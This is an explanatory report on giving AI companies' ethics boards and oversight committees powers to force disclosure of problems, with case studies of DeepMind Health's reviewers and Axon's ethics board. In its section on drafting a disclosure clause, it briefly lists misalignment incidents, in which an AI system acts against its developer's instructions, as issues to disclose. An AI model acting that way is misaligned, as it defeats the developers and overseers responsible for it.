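# Committees that can force AI developers to disclose problems, and whether they restrain the profit motive

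## What a power to force disclosure is, and how a committee can be given it

Several companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have set up boards, trusts or outside panels to put safety or ethics ahead of revenue. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a safety committee that can halt releases of its models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a trust that elects part of its board of directors. Google, Meta and the police-equipment maker Axon have each at some point appointed panels of outside experts. When these bodies find a problem that the company would rather keep to itself, some can only give advice in private, while a few can make the problem public.

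The pressure on such bodies comes from the money at stake. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, ChatGPT's debut in November 2022 set off a race to develop and monetise AI, and within a few months Microsoft had put $10 billion into OpenAI. A company in such a race loses revenue when it delays a product, and may lose more when customers learn of a flaw in it. It also knows far more about its own systems than outsiders do, and a body that can force disclosure removes some of that advantage.

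### Four separate powers

An information right entitles a body to inspect a company's documents and systems and question its staff. For example, a reviewer has an information right if they can demand a model's internal test results and question the engineers who ran the tests, even if they must keep everything they learn confidential.

A publication right lets a committee publish its own findings without the company's approval. The independent directors of the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's used something close to one in July 2021, when they announced, over the objections of the company's owner, Unilever, that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's licence. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) recounts the episode.

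A power to compel disclosure lets its holder make a company publish something it would rather keep private. A committee would have this power if it could order the company to release, within thirty days, its records of an incident in which a model ignored instructions.

A release veto is the power to delay or halt the release of a model or product. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has one because, according to Fried and Reiter, it can block any action by OpenAI's for-profit company that relates to safety and security.

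A body can have one of these powers without the others. A committee that can only veto releases can stop a dangerous model without customers, regulators or rival developers ever learning why. A right to publish is of little use to a panel that sees only what the company chooses to show it. A company forced to publish usually writes the text itself, so the public gets data that only the company has, in the company's preferred wording.

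Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, announced on 26 March 2019, had none of the four. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) listed eight members, including a philosopher, a behavioural economist and a former US deputy secretary of state. They would consider hard questions such as facial recognition and offer "diverse perspectives to inform our work". Google planned to hold four meetings that year, starting in April, and publish a report summarising the discussions. According to Reuters' *Google to pull plug on AI ethics council* (2019), the council was meant to produce recommendations.

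The council lasted nine days. Google employees campaigned against one member, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Another member resigned, and the presence of a drone company executive revived worries about military uses of AI, according to Inquirer Technology's *Google disbands artificial intelligence ethics board* (2019). On 4 April Google added a note above its original announcement saying that it was ending the council because it could not function as the company had wanted. The episode shows that a company can close a purely advisory body by its own decision. It is not evidence of whether Google would have taken the council's advice, because the dispute was over who sat on it.

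### Directors' duties and investors' claims

The people who decide whether a company releases a model or discloses a flaw ultimately answer to its board of directors. Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act for the benefit of the organisation and its purpose. In an ordinary business corporation, that benefit is largely the stockholders' financial gain. The law of the US state of Delaware governs both Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company. Under that law, directors of a conventional company may consider other people's interests only so far as this benefits the stockholders financially, according to a briefing by the law firm Cooley, *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change of Control* (2026).

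The Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis used the sale of Twitter as an example in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Elon Musk's offer was so far above what the directors' advisers thought the company was worth that turning it down would have breached the directors' duty, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run a public forum. The same logic applies to safety. Directors of an ordinary company can justify holding back a flawed product by arguing that a scandal would cost stockholders more than a delay, but that argument is weaker if a scandal is unlikely.

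A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must, under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and the specific public benefit named in its charter. OpenAI's for-profit company and Anthropic are both PBCs. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share offering, gives the company's public benefit as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity.

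In practice, the form gives directors more freedom than it takes away. They satisfy their duty if a decision is informed, they have no personal stake in it, and it is not so poor that nobody of sound judgment would approve it. The public benefit provisions create no duty to the outsiders who would benefit. Only stockholders can sue over the balance, and they must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million if that is less. For a private company worth $1 trillion, the threshold would be $20 billion.

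A court first applied these rules on 29 July 2026. A private PBC that needed capital had agreed to a financing that would raise its investors' stake from about 25% to nearly 85%, and other stockholders sued the committee of directors that had negotiated it. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues report in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that the court dismissed the claims. It held that a PBC's directors cannot simply seek the best price for stockholders when control changes hands, and it gave the committee's informed, disinterested decision wide protection.

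Being a public benefit corporation (PBC) does very little to make a company disclose problems. Under the Delaware Code, a PBC must report to its stockholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit. The directors choose the objectives and standards for that report, and the public has a right to see it only if the company's charter or bylaws grant one. Directors therefore have good legal protection if they publish an embarrassing safety finding that reduces profit, and much the same protection if they withhold it.

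Investors can push for profit without arguing against safety. They can decline to fund the next round or, if they have enough votes, elect different directors. Employees who hold shares gain or lose along with them. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu of the Wharton School described Anthropic as asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that safety may not keep up. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press in the article ABC News carried that the real test comes when the public benefit turns out to be costly. A disclosure power is one way to bring about that test, since it penalizes a company for staying silent.

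### Five design choices

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) divides the design of an ethics board into five choices: its responsibilities, its legal structure, its membership, how it decides and whether its decisions bind the company, and its resources. The paper defines an ethics board as any collective body intended to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour. It is about reducing large-scale risks in general and discusses disclosure only in places, but all five choices affect disclosure.

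Among the responsibilities they list, advising the directors does least for disclosure, because an ethics board usually cannot force directors to do anything. Helping with risk assessments does more, because a board that can commission an outside audit or a red team (people who attack a system to find its weak points) produces its own findings and need not wait for the company's. A board that serves as a contact point for whistleblowers hears things that management would not have passed on, provided that employees trust it. Reviewing what research the company publishes can work against openness, because the board might also write a policy on findings that others could misuse, and the people who ought to expose problems would then also have the job of withholding information.

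A board's legal structure creates a trade-off between its right to information and its right to publish. An internal board, made up of employees, gets much of its information by default and knows how the company works. But senior management can disband it, its decisions have no legal force, and its members have less protection if they argue for something unwelcome. An external board is a separate legal entity whose contract can bind the company. It is more independent but less informed, since it must rely on public information and what the company decides to share. Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to accept an external board because of the control they would give up. A company that does accept one can still withhold information, so an external board needs a written right to information far more than an internal one does.

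Members' influence on disclosure depends mainly on their independence and how much time they have. A company that picks every new member can shift the board's direction over the years, which is a reason to let the board choose its own successors after the first appointments. Schuett and colleagues would allow the removal of a member only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as a breach of the board's code of conduct, and never for the substance of a decision. They found no external board whose members appeared to work full time, and a few hours a month leaves little time to read test reports and spot what is missing from them. Members can also disclose a problem by resigning in public, which requires no clause, but they can do this only once, and the board loses the people most willing to object.

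Voting rules can decide whether a board publishes its findings. A board of ten that publishes by simple majority needs six votes if the rules count all members, but only four if they count those present and seven attend. Schuett and colleagues warn that requiring a high majority or quorum (the minimum number who must take part) biases a board towards inaction, and that a board which can hold special meetings only at the company's request cannot respond to an emergency. The rules should also specify who sees the minutes.

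The contract with an external board can make the board's decisions binding on the company and attach penalties. It may also let the company's directors override the board, for instance by the same majority that the board needed. Even when a decision is binding, the board cannot force the company to comply, and the worst legal consequence of refusing, on their account, is liability for breach of contract. In 2023 they knew of only one ethics board with binding powers, Meta's Oversight Board, whose binding decisions concerned content on Facebook and Instagram.

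The remaining means are informal. A board without binding powers can make its decision public and provoke an outcry, its members can threaten to resign, shareholders can campaign, and employees can threaten to leave. Most of these depend on somebody outside the boardroom knowing what the board decided, so a right to publish can give even an advisory body some leverage. Employees' threats to leave can also work against a body that puts safety first. In November 2023, most of OpenAI's staff threatened to go to Microsoft, and its nonprofit board reversed its dismissal of the chief executive, Sam Altman.

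A board needs money and information. A company that pays a board directly can use the payments to influence it, so Schuett and colleagues prefer an indirect route, such as a trust that the company funds several years ahead. They also warn that a company may withhold or misrepresent information, deliver it late, or bury the important part in a long document, and that it may do some of this unintentionally. They recommend combining information from internal auditors, outside assurance firms, a few trusted employees, and whistleblowers, whose reports may lean negative as management's lean positive. A board with a strong right to publish will still publish roughly what management is content to see published if management is its only source of information.

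### What a disclosure clause must settle

After making these choices, a company still has to write the committee's power over disclosure into a contract, charter or bylaws. A general promise of transparency leaves most of the difficult points unsettled.

Someone must have the right to start the disclosure process. If it takes a majority of the committee, a divided committee will stay silent. If any one member can do it, the company will face more disclosures, some of them ill-founded. If only management can refer a matter, the clause is close to worthless, because its purpose is to force disclosure when management stays silent.

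The clause also needs to define a concerning issue. A list is easy to apply, and might include a misalignment incident (an AI system acting against its developer's instructions or intentions), a test result above a danger threshold the company set, a security breach, and a departure from the company's published safety policy. But a list leaves out whatever its drafters did not foresee. A general standard, such as anything material to public safety, covers more, but whether an issue meets it can be disputed each time. Near misses are worth naming explicitly, because a company can otherwise argue that it has nothing to report since no harm occurred.

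A disclosure deadline works only if it runs from a date the company cannot postpone, such as the day the committee gives notice. For a flaw in an unreleased model, the deadline should fall before the product goes on sale, so that customers can learn of the problem before they buy. Publishing a security flaw before a fix exists helps attackers, so a sensible clause would allow a longer period for security flaws but still set an outer limit.

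Most companies will insist on exceptions for trade secrets, for technical detail that would help somebody cause harm, and for legal privilege, which protects a company's confidential communications with its lawyers. Each exception has a proper use, but any of them can be read broadly enough to defeat the disclosure requirement. Almost anything about how a model works might count as a trade secret, and a company that runs an internal investigation through its lawyers may claim privilege over much of the result. The usual compromise is to redact passages before publication. If the company alone decides what to redact, it takes back much of the publication right it gave. The clause could send disputed passages to a neutral third party, or at least require the published version to mark each redaction and state the ground for it.

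The company may also refuse to disclose. If the worst it faces is liability for breach of contract, and the penalty is smaller than the damage from publication, it may choose to pay the penalty and stay silent. A better remedy, which needs no court, is to let the committee publish its own account if the company has not published by the deadline. This works only if the committee already holds the evidence, which is another reason to secure its right to information first.

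Finally, experts disagree about how well members should be protected from dismissal. Schuett and colleagues want members to be safe from removal over the substance of their decisions. Fried and Reiter, corporate law scholars at Harvard, accept the common worry that guardians of a company's mission will do too little under pressure from founders, investors and employees with shares, but argue that guardians may also do too much. After the Ben & Jerry's announcement, Unilever faced boycotts, lawsuits and divestment by several US states. In 2022 it overrode the directors and gave the Israeli licensee what it needed to go on selling in perpetuity, the opposite of what the directors had wanted. Fried and Reiter therefore see sense in an arrangement they found at Anthropic, where a large enough majority of stockholders could end the trust and remove the directors it had appointed.

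Their evidence is thin for this purpose. By their own count, only two firms have ever fully insulated such guardians from investors, and the Ben & Jerry's directors announced a contested business decision rather than a safety problem with a product. Their remedy also has a clear drawback, because members who know that investors can dismiss them will think about investors before they publish. A disclosure clause matters most for the findings that would damage investors most.

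### An illustration in numbers

An invented case shows how disclosure is supposed to restrain the profit motive. A company has a new model with a flaw that only its staff know about. Releasing the model early earns the company 100 million, but if the public learns of the flaw, it loses 400 million in customers, legal costs and reputation. If the company cares only about money, it releases early whenever the chance of exposure is below 25%, because the expected loss is then less than the 100 million it gains.

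Suppose that without a committee, the chance that the problem becomes public through leaks or journalists is 10%. The expected cost is 40 million, and the company releases. If a committee with a publication right raises the chance to 60%, the expected cost becomes 240 million, and the company waits. The prospect of publication changes the company's decision, even though the committee has not vetoed or published anything.

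Suppose a weaker committee learns of only 30% of flaws and publishes only 30% of those, so it exposes 9% of all flaws. If this is independent of the 10% chance of exposure through leaks and journalists, the flaw stays hidden with a probability of 0.90 × 0.91, or about 82%. The chance of exposure is then about 18%, and the expected cost is about 72 million. At that cost the company still releases, as it would with no committee.

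By the same arithmetic, the committee starts to matter when it lifts the chance of exposure from 10% to 25%, which requires it to expose one flaw in six by itself. If the share of flaws it learns about equals the share of those it publishes, each must be above about 41%. To reach the strong case's 60% chance of exposure, each must be about 75%. Because the two shares multiply, a committee with a strong right to publish can still expose few flaws if its right to information is weak.

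The model leaves out a good deal. The 400 million covers only the company's loss, so a flaw that would do enormous harm to the public but little to the company's finances barely affects the result. In the model, the loss is also the same however the news gets out, although a company that discloses a problem early may well lose less than one that a committee exposes. The gain from early release would be larger if a rival were about to launch, and then even the strong committee might fail to change the decision. Directors of a PBC may lawfully give weight to considerations that the model omits. Some of what a committee publishes will also be mistaken, and will harm a company that did nothing wrong.

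The model's most serious omission is any link between what the committee learns and what it publishes. If the committee can punish the company for a problem, staff have a reason to tell it less. They may put less in writing, route the matter through lawyers, or not run the test that would have revealed the flaw. Suppose the weak committee wins a stronger clause and now publishes 90% of what it learns, up from 30%, but staff become guarded and it hears about only 10% of flaws, down from 30%. It still exposes 9% of flaws, so the chance of exposure is still about 18% and the company still releases early.

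## DeepMind Health's independent reviewers, 2016 to 2018

In February 2016, DeepMind, a British AI company that Google had bought in 2014, started a health division and announced a panel of nine outside reviewers. Unlike Google's 2019 advisory council, which could only give advice, the reviewers had the right to get information from DeepMind and to publish their findings. They could not block a release or make DeepMind itself publish anything. They produced two annual reports before the health division moved to Google and the panel ended.

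### The Royal Free agreement

The division's first product, Streams, was a phone app that alerted doctors and nurses to acute kidney injury, sudden kidney damage that causes no early symptoms. It displayed alerts from a standard National Health Service (NHS) formula and did not use AI. DeepMind developed it with the Royal Free, an NHS trust that runs a London hospital. The Royal Free signed an agreement with Google UK Limited, a DeepMind affiliate, on 30 September 2015, according to Inside Privacy's *UK hospital DeepMind trial failed to comply with UK data protection law*. The trust sent DeepMind identifiable records of 1.6 million patients that October and November, going back five years, for testing the app.

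*New Scientist* ran a critical article about the arrangement in April 2016. The privacy campaign group medConfidential complained that June, as it recalled in *Google DeepMind and the Royal Free* (2017), a letter to the National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of health data. In November the Royal Free ended its agreement with Google UK and signed two new ones with DeepMind. Powis (2016), the hospital's medical director, enclosed the documents, all dated 10 November, with a letter to the National Data Guardian.

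### What the reviewers could see and publish

Mustafa Suleyman, one of DeepMind's founders, chose the reviewers himself. In its first annual report, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) noted that none of them had worked with him before, but called his method of selection ad hoc. The reviewers elected Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament, as chair. They were unpaid in the first year, as a mark of independence. DeepMind gave them £50,000 a year for a secretariat and outside experts, whom they chose without needing its approval. They spent £59,315, and DeepMind agreed to raise the budget when they asked.

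According to Huppert's *A New model for oversight of technology companies?*, the reviewers could have any information they wanted except confidential patient data. They read unredacted contracts, and analysts they hired went into the data centre. They signed a short pledge instead of a non-disclosure agreement and could talk to the press at any time.

The reviewers' freedom to publish also limited what they could learn. Huppert explains that because they had not promised confidentiality, DeepMind could not tell them about confidential matters at Alphabet, Google's parent company. They therefore had less information about the company where the most important commercial decisions were likely to be made.

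Neither report mentions any right for DeepMind to edit or delay the yearly report. The reviewers set their own timetable, and Huppert writes that the company "had no say on what we wrote". Suleyman wrote the foreword to the first report before he had read the rest, according to *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health* (Suleyman and King, 2017). The trade publication Digital Health did call that report "delayed" in *DeepMind Health told to change its public perception* (2017). The reviewers had expected two official inquiries into the Royal Free data to finish first, which may explain the wait, and there is no evidence that DeepMind caused it.

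The terms changed slightly in the second year. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) agreed to give DeepMind at least five working days' notice of anything it published outside the yearly report. DeepMind could respond but had no right to alter the text. It also got the final say on new members, which over several years could have mattered more than the notice period.

### The first report

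For their July 2017 report, the reviewers commissioned an audit from a security firm, First Base Technologies. Its analysts spent two weeks examining the Streams app, the interface that connects it to other systems, the servers, the data centre and the development process. They found 11 weaknesses, 10 of low severity and one of medium. According to the audit, the medium one allowed any user on the network to change some server files. DeepMind Health replied in *Independent Reviewers* (2017) that only people logged in to a server could do this, and agreed to reduce the number of such files. The reviewers published the audit in full.

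A year later the reviewers wrote that DeepMind had dealt with these issues and that they saw no need for another audit. But DeepMind's reply, which they printed alongside, described only one fix as complete, and only for logins. Two others were still being planned, one of them delayed by outside software. The weaknesses were minor, but the reviewers seem to have counted planned fixes as finished.

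They also asked a lawyer at the firm Mills & Reeve whether DeepMind had broken the law. He concluded that it had acted only as a data processor, which handles personal data on another organisation's instructions. The Royal Free was the data controller, which decides how the data is used and carries most of the legal responsibility. He found no evidence that DeepMind had broken its contracts or breached confidence. The reviewers therefore left the lawfulness of the testing to the regulator, and criticised only the unclear original agreement and DeepMind's failure to calm public fears about Google.

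The director of the Royal Statistical Society, in comments collected by the Science Media Centre, praised the panel's access, its budget and the absence of non-disclosure agreements, but medConfidential treated the panel's report as an alibi for DeepMind. The reviewers had called for a way to test products without compromising confidential patient information, and medConfidential replied that such methods already existed and that DeepMind had used none of them. According to Quartz's *Even the experts probing DeepMind aren't clear how it uses health data*, the reviewers did not seem entirely sure how the company applied AI to health data. They also had no role in reviewing the Royal Free, so they could examine only DeepMind's side of the agreement that had caused the controversy.

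### The Information Commissioner's ruling

Two days before the first report came out, the Information Commissioner, who enforces UK data protection law, ruled that the Royal Free had broken the Data Protection Act by giving DeepMind the records. The hospital's failings included not adequately telling patients about the test, according to her office's announcement, ICO's *Royal Free* (2017). She imposed no fine, but the hospital had to sign an undertaking to establish a proper legal basis for the project, complete a privacy impact assessment and commission an audit. The ICO's terms also let her publish the audit's results as she saw fit.

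The Royal Free and DeepMind signed the new data agreement eight months before the ruling and the panel's report, so neither can have prompted it. The reviewers linked the agreement to criticism in the press. The Commissioner's inquiry lasted about a year, so it was probably under way when they signed and may have added to the pressure.

After July 2017, the Commissioner affected the handling of patient data more than the panel did, because she could demand action from the hospital. The law firm Linklaters carried out the audit and in 2018 found the Royal Free's use of Streams lawful, though it asked for improvements. Some doubt remained, and in August 2018 the ICO asked the National Data Guardian for her opinion of the audit's approach to confidentiality, accepting that she might see the matter quite differently (*Common law duty of confidentiality*, 2018).

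The ruling's formal findings were against the hospital, but DeepMind responded by admitting mistakes of its own. In *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned*, Suleyman and King (2017) wrote that the company had underestimated the rules on patient data and should have publicised its work in 2015.

The panel's influence is easier to see in the product and in how DeepMind consulted the public. Human-factors specialists hired by the reviewers had doubts about a button in Streams that asked clinicians whether they would see a patient. DeepMind replaced the yes-or-no answer with three options, one of which keeps the alert in the inbox until someone has dealt with it. The reviewers found that public engagement had changed more than any other part of DeepMind Health's work since their first report.

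### The business model and ties to Google

The second report, in June 2018, set out 12 principles for health technology companies, including principles against excessive profits from the public sector and against monopoly. DeepMind agreed that the reviewers would judge it against these principles each year.

The reviewers also asked how DeepMind Health would make money. They saw no plan to sell patient data or use it for advertising, and the contracts they read clearly restricted how DeepMind could use the data. But the company had not settled where its revenue would come from, and the reviewers warned that people would suspect a hidden profit motive if it stayed silent. According to Privacy International's *DeepMind ethics panel warns of potential for Alphabet monetisation demands*, Huppert feared that Alphabet might push DeepMind to use its access to data to earn monopoly profits.

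DeepMind's promises about Google were also unclear. DeepMind said on its website that data would never be connected to Google accounts or services, but a breast-screening project was due to use a Google cloud service. The reviewers accepted that Google's cloud was secure, but wanted DeepMind to explain plainly what the promise meant. They also asked what would stop Alphabet or a new chief executive from abandoning commitments that went beyond the law, and urged DeepMind to entrench the health division's separation from its owners.

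DeepMind answered the main recommendations in its 2017 reply, in further replies that the reviewers printed in 2018, and in King's (2018) post, *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*.

| Year | Recommendation | DeepMind's response |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Respond positively to the Information Commissioner | Admitted its own mistakes and offered the Royal Free help with its undertaking |
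| 2017 | Publish future public-sector contracts with few or no redactions | Agreed, and published redacted agreements with further hospitals |
| 2017 | Fix the security weaknesses | Completed one fix for logins and planned others |
| 2017 | Involve medical professional bodies early | Met several royal colleges and set up advisory groups |
| 2017 | Develop a public engagement strategy | Held patient events and formed a user group, but had no cohesive plan for following up its priorities, in the reviewers' view |
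| 2017 | Consider the effects of Streams on performance management, staffing and litigation | Replied that it had not designed the app for the first two, and that its logs could serve as legal evidence |
| 2017 | Pay reviewers and formalise their appointment | Agreed to £6,157 a year each |
| 2018 | Widen user testing and make the patient group more diverse | Promised to do both |
| 2018 | Be open about the business model | Said it was still developing one and would share its ideas later |
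| 2018 | Specify what data could pass to the rest of Alphabet | Promised more clarity about its contracts and repeated that hospitals controlled the data |
| 2018 | Make public commitments survive a change of leadership or a decision by the owners | Gave no specific answer |

DeepMind acted on much of the advice about its product, contracts and consultation, and doing so probably cost it little revenue. It postponed or did not address the questions about profit and control. Neither report records a case in which the reviewers stopped or delayed a deployment. DeepMind did not charge for the early stages of its work, so the panel never faced a direct choice between a safety concern and a large sum of money.

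### How the panel ended

On 13 November 2018, five months after the second report, DeepMind announced that its health division would move to Google, Research Professional News reported. The team behind Streams joined a new business, Google Health, while the health research stayed with DeepMind. The panel closed, although three new reviewers had been due to replace departing members.

DeepMind said the panel focused on the UK and was "unlikely to be the right structure" for an international business, according to Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App*. This explanation is plausible, since the panel did focus on the NHS, but the same reasoning could equally have justified adding foreign members or setting up a second panel. Huppert writes that neither DeepMind nor Google Health later used an equivalent approach.

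There may also have been friction before the closure. Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*, citing an April 2019 *Wall Street Journal* report, says members had questioned their access to information, the power of their recommendations and DeepMind's independence from Google. This seems to conflict with Huppert's account of nearly unlimited access, though the barrier around Alphabet may explain part of the difference.

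Privacy advocates saw the transfer as a breach of public trust, according to BIIA's *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data*. Suleyman had promised in 2016 that patient data would never be linked to Google's accounts, products or services. Huppert was less worried, because the hospitals still controlled the data. He later called the panel's record a "mixed bag", saying it had improved how DeepMind Health worked but had not lasted long enough or become well enough known to show the public that the company deserved trust.

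The hospitals had better protection against the reorganisation than the reviewers did. Dominic King of DeepMind Health said in BenefitsPRO's *Google's foray into health records* (2018) that DeepMind could not move the hospitals' contracts to Google without their consent. The Information Commissioner also expected the measures from her audits to remain in place. The reviewers had only a pledge and a budget from a division that its owners could abolish. After the reorganisation, they were still free to speak but no longer had access to anything new.

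A panel could survive such a move if its agreement bound any business that took over the work, guaranteed the panel's funding for several years and let the panel report on the reorganisation before it took effect. The reviewers saw the danger in June 2018 and asked DeepMind to protect its public commitments from its owners, but they did not ask it to protect the panel in the same way.

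## Axon's ethics board and the Taser drone, 2018 to 2022

Nine outside experts on Axon's AI ethics board gave up their access to the company by resigning publicly in June 2022, whereas DeepMind's reviewers had lost theirs in a reorganisation. Axon, called Taser until 2017, makes Taser electroshock weapons and is the largest US producer of police body cameras. It set up the board in 2018 to advise it on new products for the police. The board could not veto a product's release, and confidentiality agreements limited what it could publish.

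### The board's terms

The board first met on 26 April 2018. *Police Body Cameras Could Get Facial Recognition Technology* (Segarra, 2018) reported that Axon was then considering adding face recognition to its body cameras. That day, more than 40 civil rights and technology groups wrote to the board, urging it to declare real-time face recognition on body cameras unethical in every case. Most of the civil liberties and racial justice advocates Axon had invited to join had declined, some partly because members had to sign non-disclosure agreements.

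By June 2019 the board had eleven members, including computer scientists, lawyers, privacy experts and people from law enforcement. The board's *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) describes how it was chosen and funded. Axon chose the first members, who then suggested others for the board to ratify. It paid each member $5,000 a year and another $5,000 for each of two full meetings. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, staffed the board and received $20,000 from Axon towards its costs.

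In a list of operating principles, Axon promised to let the board discuss any new AI application or police technology that might carry substantial ethical risks, and to consult it before launching a product that raised ethical concerns. It also promised to give the board details of its algorithms and the data behind them. These commitments in effect gave the board a right to information, and in 2019 its members reported that Axon had never refused them any. However, they had learned of one product only shortly before the meeting where they were to discuss it.

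The board's publication right was weaker. Members had to keep everything about a product in development confidential until Axon made the product public, or permanently if Axon dropped it. Within those limits, the board could report on its work. When Axon launched the board, it promised one or two public reports a year, according to Biometric Update's *Axon creates AI-focused ethics board*. The board published two in 2019 and one in February 2021, according to the Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board*.

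### Face recognition in 2019

In its first report, the board concluded that face recognition was too unreliable to justify its use on body cameras. Error rates were higher for people of colour, women and the young. The board wanted much greater accuracy and equal performance across such groups before it would reconsider, and it asked Axon to commit not to develop face-matching products.

Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, agreed when the report came out. He said Axon would not sell face matching on its body cameras "at this time", citing technical limits as well as ethical concerns, according to Complex's *Taser Company Axon Isn't Down With Cops Using Facial Recognition Tech*.

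The decision probably cost Axon little. The company had told the board that none of its staff were building face matching into a product, and batteries could not power continuous face scanning through an officer's shift. Axon also continued its laboratory research and kept working on software that detects faces without identifying them, which helps police redact footage before releasing it. The decision may have lost Axon some sales, since Smith (2025) recalled in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras* that "Agencies wanted it", but neither Smith nor the board put a figure on them.

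Two lesser-known cases are better evidence of the board's influence, because they concerned products that Axon had already built or was preparing to sell. Axon adopted nearly all of the board's recommendations on Fleet 3, a camera system for police cars that reads licence plates, according to the Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board releases update on recent work*, though the Policing Project staffed the board. Board members also took credit for Axon's withdrawal of a tool for collecting data from social media. They said Axon rejected their advice on other occasions, but did not specify which.

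### The vote on a drone pilot

In 2021 Axon told the board that it planned to develop a Taser that could be mounted on a drone or robot. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) describes the year of deliberation that followed. An ordinary Taser has a range of at most 25 feet, so police facing an armed person often use a gun instead. A Taser on a drone might save that person's life without putting an officer in danger.

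The board considered only this use, and designed a pilot programme for it before deciding whether the pilot should happen. A human would have to make each decision to fire, and the weapon would stay locked until a supervisor approved. Local legislators would have to authorise the programme. Police would publish video of each incident, and Axon could disable the drones of any force that misused them.

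Members also asked whether Tasers lead police to use force more often, and Axon paid for a review of the research. Only three studies addressed cause and effect. In Chicago, officers used force 10% more often after they received Tasers and did not use their guns any less. In a British study, force was 23% more frequent on shifts with Taser-equipped officers, but the researchers had not assigned the Tasers at random. Officers in Las Vegas used Tasers in place of more serious force, but only in a training exercise.

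In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against the pilot, even assuming Axon would adopt every safeguard. The four in favour pointed out that US police shoot and kill more than 1,000 people a year, and they thought the safeguards were good enough for a trial in a few cities. The majority doubted the safeguards would hold in practice, because the United States has about 18,000 police agencies of very uneven quality, and officers dismissed by one often find work at another.

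Members also discussed competition. If Axon sold the first such drone, it could set a high standard for the industry. But rivals might follow with drones that had fewer controls, which would put pressure on Axon to weaken its own.

### The announcement and the resignations

On 24 May 2022 a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon announced in a press release that it had "formally begun development" of a remotely operated Taser drone to stop mass shootings. Its executives talked about keeping the drones in school ceilings and guiding them with the schools' cameras. The board had mentioned school shootings only briefly as a possible use and had never assessed that use.

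Axon told the members about the plan shortly before announcing it, and they objected strongly. Barry Friedman, the law professor who chaired the board, said he had "begged" Smith not to go ahead without consulting it, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023).

The members considered the announcement a breach of Axon's promise to consult them, and they seem to have the stronger case. The operating principles covered even technologies that Axon was merely considering, and Axon had formally begun development. Axon could reply that it had not launched a product and that one of its promises applied only before a launch, but the operating principles were broader than that promise.

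On Sunday 5 June one member, Wael Abd-Almageed, told Reuters that he and eight colleagues were leaving the twelve-member board. Later that day Smith said that Axon was pausing the project "in light of feedback", according to Al Arabiya's *Axon halts Taser drone work* (2022). (Schuett and colleagues put the board's size at eleven, which was the figure in 2019.)

The nine members who resigned published their reasons the next day in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). They described the vote against even a narrow pilot and said Axon had bypassed its commitment to consult them. For years they had warned the company against real-time, persistent surveillance, and it was now proposing such surveillance for schools. They accepted that they were only advisers, but had "lost faith in Axon's ability to be a responsible partner". The board disbanded soon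 afterwards.

Smith rejected the charge that Axon was exploiting the shootings and said the drone idea belonged in the public debate about school safety, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). In a statement that Police Magazine quoted, he admitted that Axon had moved quickly, but called the school drone "an idea, not a product". This is hard to reconcile with his statement in the 2 June press release that Axon would "begin formal product development".

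Smith also defended the board's lack of power. In *It scares the living daylights out of a lot of us*, he argued that if the board could govern the company, Axon would have to appoint more people with "pro-public safety views", which would defeat the purpose of having outside advice. He added that the former police chiefs on the board had supported the drone. The trade-off he described is real, since a company will choose members more cautiously if they can overrule it. But it does not explain why Axon could not have waited a few weeks to hear what its advisers thought about using the drone in schools.

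### Drones and face recognition after 2022

In September 2022 Axon introduced a replacement, the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which advises on a limited number of products each year. The Markup found in 2023 that an Axon executive vice president led the council and that its website had no public reports or operating principles. The old board's reports had also disappeared from Axon's website, although the Policing Project kept copies on its own site.

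By January 2023 Axon was promoting the armed drone again, at its TASERCON conference, according to the Policing Project's *ION Takeaways*. That April the company described armed robots as an early concept that it still saw reasons to explore, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. A shareholder, the Jubitz Family Foundation, proposed that Axon stop developing Taser drones, citing the company's failure to consult the ethics board. Axon replied that police could have used a drone instead of lethal force in an estimated 57% of fatal shootings, but it did not share its analysis with The Markup.

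In September 2023 Axon told The Markup that it was still researching the Taser drone and had none for sale. It did not directly answer whether the new council was advising on the project. Axon has since expanded its drone business, announcing a $1.2 billion deal in November 2026 to become the exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police in the United States and Canada (Roebuck, 2026, *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police*). The deal gives Axon a much larger market for an armed drone if it ever builds one, but it is not evidence that the company has gone back to arming drones.

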